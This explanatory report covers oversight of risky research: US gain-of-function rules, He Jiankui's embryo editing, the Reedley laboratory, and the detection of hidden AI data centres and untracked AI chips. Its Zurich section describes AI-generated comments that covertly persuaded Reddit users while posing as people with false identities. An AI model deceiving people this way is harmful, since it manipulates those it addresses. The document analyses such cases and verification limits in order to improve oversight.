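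Both categories depended on experts forecasting whether the outcome had a "non-trivial likelihood" of occurring. Experts did not have to be confident that it would occur, and they could disregard outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

### Who reviews them

Under the 2024 policy, a proposal would go through these steps:

1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, compares the plan with the listed agents and outcomes and reports a possible match in the grant application.
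2. The funding agency judges the scientific merit. If it is thinking of paying for the work, it notifies the investigator's institution.
3. A committee at the institution decides whether the work falls into either category. If so, it weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks.
4. The agency checks the committee's assessment. For Category 2 work, the government department above the agency also convenes a panel from several disciplines to advise on it.
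5. The experiment starts only after the agency approves the plan. If a surprising result later brings the work into either category, the investigator must stop and report it.

The oversight process begins with the investigator's own judgement. A conscientious scientist who needs a grant will trigger it, but one who misdescribes the work may not, and one who never applies for a grant will not. Agencies could ask for more information about any proposal they received, but not about work that was never proposed to them.

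The main penalty for ignoring the policy was that an institution could lose federal funding, including funding for its other life-science research. Where agencies had the legal authority, they were also to make institutions with federal grants review their privately funded work in the same way. The policy "strongly encouraged" laboratories with no federal funding to do something similar, but the funding penalty could not apply to them.

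Oversight depends on federal funding because the executive branch can attach conditions to its own grants, but regulating other research generally takes an act of Congress. Congress has passed such a law for select agents, and anyone who possesses them must follow its rules, whoever funds the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a set of overlapping policies, some covering only select agents and others only federally funded research.

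### The replacement rules

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. He also gave them 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the powers to carry it out.

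The 120-day deadline passed at the beginning of September 2025. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported that no new policy had appeared and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, still seemed to be paying for risky virology. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

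The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes similar to the earlier nine. It covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still be funded, but a new independent review body must first conclude that it does not meet the definition of dangerous. Investigators must state in writing whether each proposal falls under the policy, and an official at their institution must certify the application. Investigators who deliberately make a false statement can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions could face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money by deception.

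The new body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which investigators deny that the policy applies. A random audit of 25 per cent would still miss any given false statement three times out of four. The funding agencies might also catch it, since they must check the statements on all proposals they are considering.

Much of this system is not yet running. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still had the policy on its "watchlist" and showed no NIH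 guidance for it.

Privately funded research remains the largest gap. Institutions with federal life-science funding must now report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year. Laboratories without such funding are again only strongly encouraged to do so, though ignoring this may count against them if they later seek federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that an interagency working group was still considering the question. In August, NIH (2026) published a separate draft policy on laboratory safety that would cover many more organisms, but it would also apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

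### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* found registration documents for a Chinese trial involving gene-edited embryos. The Associated Press reported within hours that a woman had given birth to twin girls from the experiment. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had altered the CCR5 gene to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

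Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some knew about the pregnancy. In April 2018 he wrote to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies. According to emails that the Associated Press obtained, Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford University, urged him to get ethical approval and understood that he had. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, told him the idea was reckless and thought he might have talked him out of it. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, said he was present when some of the parents gave their consent, although his lawyers later denied that he had done any human research on the project.

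None of the people He Jiankui had told about his experiment alerted the authorities in time. Some regarded what he had told them as confidential, and others assumed that the Chinese authorities or a hospital had approved the work. It was also unclear whom an American scientist should tell about an experiment in Shenzhen. The heads of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two US academies responded in *Science* by calling for an international mechanism for researchers to raise such concerns. A World Health Organization expert committee made a similar recommendation in 2021.

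He Jiankui's paperwork included an approval from the ethics committee of a Shenzhen hospital. The hospital denied giving it and suspected the signatures were forged. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He had forged the approval and deliberately avoided supervision. His university said he had been on unpaid leave and had not told it about the work, and it dismissed him. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

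Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made it a crime. Outsiders can't easily check the official account of He Jiankui's experiment, because his trial was closed and most of the published findings came through the state news agency. For example, the investigators said He had raised the money himself, but the medical news site STAT found documents that named government bodies as funders.

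### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, freezers, vials of biological material and hundreds of mice. The occupier was Prestige Biotech, a private company connected with the sale of pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

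City and county officials spent months trying to find out what the company had and who was responsible for it. Staff from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspected the building in May 2023. They read the labels and counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite, but found no select agents. That November, a House of Representatives committee reported that the CDC had been slow to respond and had tested none of the samples, even though one freezer was labelled "Ebola". The CDC disputed the committee's criticisms.

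Most rules on dangerous research did not apply to the company. It had no federal research grant, so neither the dual-use policies nor NIH's laboratory safety guidelines covered it. The select-agent rules would have applied if inspectors had found a listed pathogen. The federal case against Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, began with charges that he had made and distributed misbranded medical tests and lied to the Food and Drug Administration, and he was not charged with doing unapproved research.

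It isn't clear that Reedley was really a research laboratory. The public evidence fits a careless and possibly fraudulent test-kit business at least as well as a secret attempt to modify pathogens. But nobody was able to ask what it was doing until Harper saw the hose, and a more dangerous private laboratory could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

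The Zurich case involved AI directly. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used a group of accounts to post 1,783 AI-generated comments there without telling the participants. The comments earned 137 deltas.

The researchers compared three ways of producing comments. One used a language model that saw only the original post, and another used a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas. The third also gave a model guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's earlier posts. Some comments claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a black man critical of Black Lives Matter. A draft paper reported that the AI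 comments persuaded people three to six times as often as a human baseline. The figure was never peer reviewed, and the researchers could not know how many of the other accounts also used AI.

An ethics committee at the university considered the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as fully as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The committee's opinion was only advisory, and the researchers went ahead. The moderators said the team switched from arguments based on people's values to arguments tailored to individuals without consulting the committee again.

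The moderators learnt of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, after collecting the data. The moderators informed the forum's members in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including consulting online communities before experiments. At first it considered the work worth publishing, but the researchers agreed not to publish it.

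### What would have helped in each case

Nothing required the company in Reedley to seek a committee's approval, so better committees would have made no difference there. Requiring a licence for every laboratory that keeps infectious material, however the laboratory is funded, would at least have given inspectors a reason to visit. He Jiankui did need approval, and he produced a false one. A clinic or a trial registry could have caught him by contacting the hospital's committee before anyone implanted an embryo. The Zurich committee identified the main problems with the application but could not stop the researchers. It needed the power to withhold approval, and somebody needed to check that the researchers ran the experiment it had reviewed.

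The way each case came to light is even less reassuring. Harper found the Reedley laboratory by chance, and the Zurich team disclosed its own experiment. He Jiankui had hired a publicist and was preparing to announce the births when journalists found his registration documents. Both he and the Zurich researchers wanted scientific credit, which they could get only by eventually disclosing their work. A small team that wanted only to use or sell its results would have less reason to come forward.

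### What tighter review costs

Many infectious-disease researchers think the American rules are already too broad. Those interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that limits on carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Researchers alter viruses partly to learn which natural mutations to worry about, so a ban might remove the risk of an accident but also some warnings about dangerous mutations.

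Some supporters of regulation are also uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it much clearer than its predecessors (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was less sure about its successor, saying in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways agencies could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A list of pathogens is easy to apply but misses new dangers, while a rule about outcomes can cover them but may leave a scientist unsure whether it applies to her own work. The change of policy may also have delayed research, with some of the projects that NIH flagged under its notices of May and June 2025 on hold for more than a year while the government wrote the new rules.

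Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the 2026 policy, replies in *Headwinds and harm* that critics confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. He says it would be a dereliction of duty not to study dangerous natural viruses. But he objects to making viruses more dangerous than they are in nature, and asks for one example in which this has helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

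That is a good answer to anyone defending the most dangerous experiments, but a weaker one to Lipsitch, who is concerned that nobody yet knows where agencies will draw the line. Clearer definitions and firm deadlines would address much of his complaint without allowing the experiments that worry Wain-Hobson. The new policy sets a target of 90 days for the independent review, and 30 for urgent cases. But almost all of the burden falls on scientists who apply for grants and answer the questions honestly, so more paperwork at universities would not have exposed the company in Reedley.

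### How much of this would work for AI

Even within biology, the American rules are much weaker for research done on a computer. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to review AI models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new government group will monitor the use of AI in biology. Most AI research has no later laboratory stage at which a review could begin, because the whole experiment takes place on computers.

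AI also has no list of dangerous agents. The nearest equivalent is a compute threshold, which works best for large training runs. A handful of chips can be enough to develop a new method, so a threshold low enough to include that work would also include a great deal of ordinary research. Regulators could instead name worrying outcomes, as the 2026 biology policy does, and require review for an experiment meant to make a model better at evading human monitoring, for instance. But researchers would have to foresee the outcome, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

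The duty to stop and report may carry over better to AI, since it depends less on prediction. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded biologist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. An AI developer could follow a similar rule when a model shows an unexpected ability. This rule would still rely on honest reporting, so it would suit known companies better than a team already hiding.

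Funding gives the American government much less influence over AI than over biology, because private companies pay for most frontier development. The government also has some influence as a customer. The War Department, for example, could make its agreements with AI companies conditional on outside review of their riskiest experiments. That would not affect a start-up that sells nothing to the government, much as oversight tied to federal funding did not reach Reedley.

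Perhaps the most useful model is a check on suppliers. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes these companies as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. A new federal standard, due to apply from 13 October 2026, requires them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the promised guidance. NIH has since told its grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new policy by July 2027. This rule also works through federal funding, but a supplier that screens every order to keep its university customers will check private buyers too.

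Some proposals for monitoring AI research would give a similar role to companies that rent out computing power. These companies could check who is renting a large cluster and ask what it is for before the work starts, whether the customer is a university or a private company. But they would learn nothing about a team that already owned the few chips it needed.

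## How large an AI data centre could go undetected?

A small team can test an idea on a few chips in an ordinary building, but training a frontier model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. The best public estimate is that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that figure is thin, and recognising a data centre in a photograph is much easier than searching a whole country for one.

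### What an outsider can see

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue that a site is an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation surveys these sites, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Some sites have chillers, which look from above like boxes with many small fans. Others have cooling towers with much larger fans, such as the 5.5-metre ones at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. The backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually an open grey lot of transformers and cables in the United States but is often indoors in China.

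Seeing these features takes high-resolution images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, says that each pixel should cover no more than 50 centimetres of ground, or less than 30 to make out the fans on a chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which show cleared land and new buildings but not fans.

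Permits can provide some of the information missing from the images. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Applications often include the address, the owner and even blueprints. But some local governments don't put permits online, and practice varies even more between countries.

A data centre's electricity demand stays nearly level day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when people go home. A utility would certainly notice a new 10 MW customer, but it might not know what the electricity was for, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. Utility records are also of little use to a foreign government unless the utility cooperates.

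Heat is a less proven sign of a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips and cooling run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists this approach as a subject for future research. A warm roof alone would be weak evidence of a data centre. The blogger Andy Masley argues, in a critique of a paper on data centres and local warming, that satellite readings of surface temperature may only show that buildings are hotter than the land around them.

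Satellites can detect exhaust gases from some data centres. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI developer SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They first detected a plume of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times the rate implied by the site's permit for permanent turbines. Most of the turbines running at the time were temporary and lacked the required pollution controls.

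Gauld and colleagues already knew where the turbines were and subtracted the pollution that the satellite had measured there before the turbines arrived, so this was not a search. They say that their method would not have detected emissions at the level the permit implied. Colossus 2 draws nearly a gigawatt, almost a hundred times the 10 MW in the public estimate, so even a very large site could escape this kind of detection if its power supply were clean.

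### Combining images with documents

An image from May 2024 of a plot in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows some storage units and two fenced construction yards. An analyst could not have told from it that a 100 MW data centre was coming. The developer, Khazna, announced the project that October and said it had broken ground, which a satellite image from the day before supports. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier, and that the steel was still incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but outsiders could use the images to question its account.

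At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, documents helped the analyst to interpret the images. The local utility had published an annotated satellite photograph that gave the capacity of one planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation, which the utility had not labelled, was about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. The utility later announced another 150 MW for the site, which supported this estimate. In spring 2025 an aircraft chartered for the purpose photographed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company's permits allowed 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

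Epoch's researchers usually learn that a site exists from news reports, company announcements, social media or existing databases, and then look for it in images. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta data centre nearby.

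Once they have found a site, they estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two fans each. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit.

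The method is not always so accurate. A cooling unit's capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values Epoch AI could find, but its researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was plainly too high. The model can't assess some Amazon buildings with tens of thousands of AI chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

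Epoch AI's survey covers 96 data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimates that these hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. An earlier edition, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, covered only 15 per cent.

The remaining 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden. Much of it is probably in places the researchers have not yet examined, because they give priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. The 46 per cent is therefore not the rate at which satellites detect data centres. Most of the owners had also made no secret of their sites, whereas a government hiding one would leave fewer announcements and public permits to start from. The researchers also warn that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a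 significant amount of compute.

### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined at what size each detection method stops working. For satellites, this depends on how unusual a site's cooling equipment would look on a building of that size. They estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. An array of towers beside such a small building is suspicious because, in the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

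| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found | Detectability without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | No distinctive feature outside |

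Power records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady 10 MW load stands out, even if it doesn't identify the customer as an AI developer. A site drawing 0.1 MW is hard to distinguish from millions of medium-sized businesses. Aircraft can observe a building from closer than satellites can, but still only from the outside, and a government can refuse them access to its airspace. Sensors for vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

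All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They derive their rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster from the number of chips that nobody has traced to an owner, not from satellite images. They stress that concealment is the least studied part of their analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the public literature suggests.

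### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The 10 MW figure is based partly on the engineering argument about cooling and partly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that detects data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

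Four sites are far too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's performance could start to decline anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study. They write that it shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

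They also report no false-alarm rate for the classifier, although a search would depend heavily on that rate. Recognising every data centre above 10 MW does not show that the classifier can tell data centres from other buildings, because a program that labelled every building a data centre would do the same.

A larger test has a similar limitation. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could sort free satellite images of infrastructure into types such as airports, power plants and data centres. Data centres were among the easiest to classify, with an F1 score of 77.6 per cent. The F1 score combines the share of real data centres that a model recognises with the share of its "data centre" labels that are right. This score is encouraging because the images had 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show individual fans. But each image was centred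 on a known piece of infrastructure, so the models only had to classify it, whereas nearly all the images in a real search would show something else.

Sources appear to disagree about how well satellites can find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, while the Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone would reveal even far larger data centres at unknown locations, because the buildings may look too generic. This is partly because Clymer's result is about recognising a data centre in an image already chosen, while the federation is considering an analyst who has to search a whole region. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one set covering a country the size of France (about 550,000 square kilometres) would cost more than $8 million even at the lowest price.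 A large government could afford that, but it would also need an automatic way to sort the images.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a government has a list of 10,000 candidate sites, and five of them are hidden AI facilities. Its test correctly flags 90 per cent of hidden facilities, a figure known as the test's sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites. Nobody has measured these rates for a real search. On average, the test would give:

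- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5;
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100;
- share of alarms that are true: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 = about 4 per cent.

The test is quite accurate, but it covers so many innocent sites that about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. A government that treated an alarm as proof would nearly always accuse the wrong people.

Now suppose it applies a second, independent test to the flagged sites, with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate:

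- true alarms: 4.5 × 0.80 = 3.6;
- false alarms: 100 × 0.05 = 5;
- share of alarms that are true: 3.6 ÷ 8.6 = about 42 per cent.

The second test cuts the government's list of suspected facilities from more than a hundred to eight or nine, but the two tests together miss an average of 1.4 of the five hidden facilities, compared with 0.5 for the first test alone.

The improvement depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an innocent site that triggers the first is no more likely than other innocent sites to trigger the second. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but some innocent sites would probably trigger both. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment. If half of the first test's false alarms also triggered the second, about 50 would remain, and only 3.6 of 53.6 alarms, or 7 per cent, would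 be true. A better second test would look for something that AI developers have and cryptocurrency miners don't, such as orders for AI chips.

The ease of finding a data centre also depends on the number of candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If the government could limit its search to 1,000 large sites, the first test alone would give 4.5 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 31 per cent of the alarms would be true. Large facilities are therefore easier to find because they look more distinctive and there are fewer other sites to confuse them with. Pilz and Heim thought their figures were probably too low, and they counted only data centres. A search for hidden ones would also have to include factories, warehouses and other buildings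 that might contain chips.

A site correctly identified as a data centre may still not be used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model that picks out AI-oriented data centres from public information about their power, cooling and density of equipment. Its developers used it only to choose which sites to investigate further.

Inspections could settle many of the remaining cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds satellite images and open sources especially helpful when inspectors can then visit suspect sites. Inspectors could visit eight or nine sites in a few weeks, or perhaps a hundred if the host government cooperated.

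### Finding a site in time

A search that eventually finds every hidden facility can still fail if the training run is over by then. The time a run takes depends on the number of chips and how much of their theoretical speed the developer achieves. For its estimates, Epoch AI takes the speed of an H100 as 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. If a developer achieved a third of that, 10,000 H100-equivalents would together perform about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about the size of those behind the most powerful systems of 2024, would then take:

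10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = about 1.5 million seconds, or 18 days.

The table extends the calculation to other sites and to the range of compute thresholds at which proposed treaties would ban a training run.

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 48 years |
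| 10,000 | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |

If runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more were banned, investigators would have years to find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents before it could finish one. If the ban started at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they would need to find the site before it opened.

Construction gives some warning, but the most informative features appear late. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Federation of American Scientists says the cooling equipment and substations are installed after the roof and walls, just before the operator starts testing the site. Until then, an analyst may see only a large building that could be a warehouse.

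Suppose a site becomes recognisable one month before it opens and analysts check each location every six months. On average, they would first see the equipment two months after the opening, by which time a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could have completed three runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. More frequent images would help, but clouds can block the view and analysts still have to study the images. Recent images are also harder for the public to get than old ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that builders are working so fast that some new facilities may be missing from the available images and maps.

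### Why the limit will not stay put

Algorithmic progress lets developers do the same work at smaller sites. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, work that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 10,000 in a little over three years. Satellites could find a 10 MW data centre as easily as before, but finding every site of that size would no longer be enough once smaller ones could do the same work. Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but they would then have to search for smaller facilities among many more candidates.

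Better chips have a similar effect, since they do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would therefore fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At 0.44 kilowatts each, 10 MW would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice today's estimate.

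Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several sites. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers have tended to put them close together with very fast connections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication to make a compute threshold harder to enforce, because developers could then reach the same total using smaller facilities. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would all be in the range where satellite detection is weak.

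Spreading out the work would also give investigators more sites to find. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the ten, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), and that site might lead them to the rest. But if the sites all looked like ordinary offices, whatever made the investigators miss one would probably make them miss the others.

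## How many AI chips are unaccounted for?

A programme that splits its computers among ten ordinary-looking offices still needs chips, and very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes EUV lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore see nearly every new AI chip, without having to search whole countries for the buildings where the chips end up.

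This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to find secret data centres. Another is that training runs could be spread over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If governments lost track of production, they could halt it as a last resort.

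### A ledger for chips

Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of accounting. At a plant that handles plutonium, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end of the period. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 89.5 kg, they call the missing half kilogram "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors investigate when a gap is larger than measurement error can explain, or when small gaps keep appearing in the same direction.

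The same sum for AI chips would be:

unaccounted for = produced − unsold − in transit − installed at known sites − retired

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one way, because each can have its own serial number. Inspectors could therefore find out which chips were missing as well as how many. But no international body keeps a register of chips, and public estimates cover only parts of what one would contain.

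| Entry | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Few factories, but no public count of finished chips | Unsold stock is hard to see |
| Sold | Company revenue, prices and analysts' reports | Prices and product mix are partly guesses |
| Installed | Surveys of data centres and company statements | Installation can take weeks or months after delivery |
| Retired | Very little | A chip that its owner has written off may still work |

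The best public figures for sales come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It does not explicitly subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference to the total because most of the world's AI computing power is only a year or two old. Retired chips would matter more to an inspector, since a few thousand of them could be enough for a small hidden programme.

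### Who owns them

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported, using Epoch AI's figures, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, roughly 25 per cent of the world total, and just over 5 per cent of the total to Chinese companies. Both percentages fit a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different, because one of Google's newest processors counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an older Nvidia A100 as about a third of one. Newspapers also report H100-equivalents as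 chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, refers to about 20 million chips.

The total is also out of date because it stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates cumulative sales by the second quarter of 2025 at about 12 million H100-equivalents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's November update, capacity in 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year. That implies roughly 31 million by the middle of 2026, about 50% more than the figure Koopmanschap and Barten used.

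Epoch AI estimates which companies have these chips, but nobody has physically tracked the chips to data centres. It starts from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue between them. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and puts whatever remains under "Other".

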